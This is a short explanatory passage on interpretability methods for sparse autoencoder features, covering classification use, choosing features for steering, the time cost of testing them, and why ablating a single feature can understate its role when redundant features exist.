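A feature that sorts customer complaints correctly on held-out texts is useful for classification even if ablating it leaves the model's output unchanged. A feature can also help describe how two datasets differ without affecting the output.

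Choosing a feature for steering requires a causal test on the behaviour the researcher wants to change. The researcher should choose the steering strength on one set of prompts and measure the result on another. Testing only a shortlist saves a lot of time. Arad and colleagues needed about six seconds per feature to compute the output score, so 100 features would take ten minutes and all 16,384 in an SAE about 27 hours. However, a shortlist based on separation leaves out features that steer well but separate poorly.

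Claiming that a model uses a feature to produce some behaviour also requires causal evidence. Ablating the feature on texts where it fires is a more relevant test than steering, which can create effects that the feature never has in normal use. But an ablation that changes nothing doesn't prove that the model ignores the property. If recipes activate ten features with similar decoder directions, ablating one may make little difference because the other nine still supply most of the same information. Ablating all ten together would be a better test.
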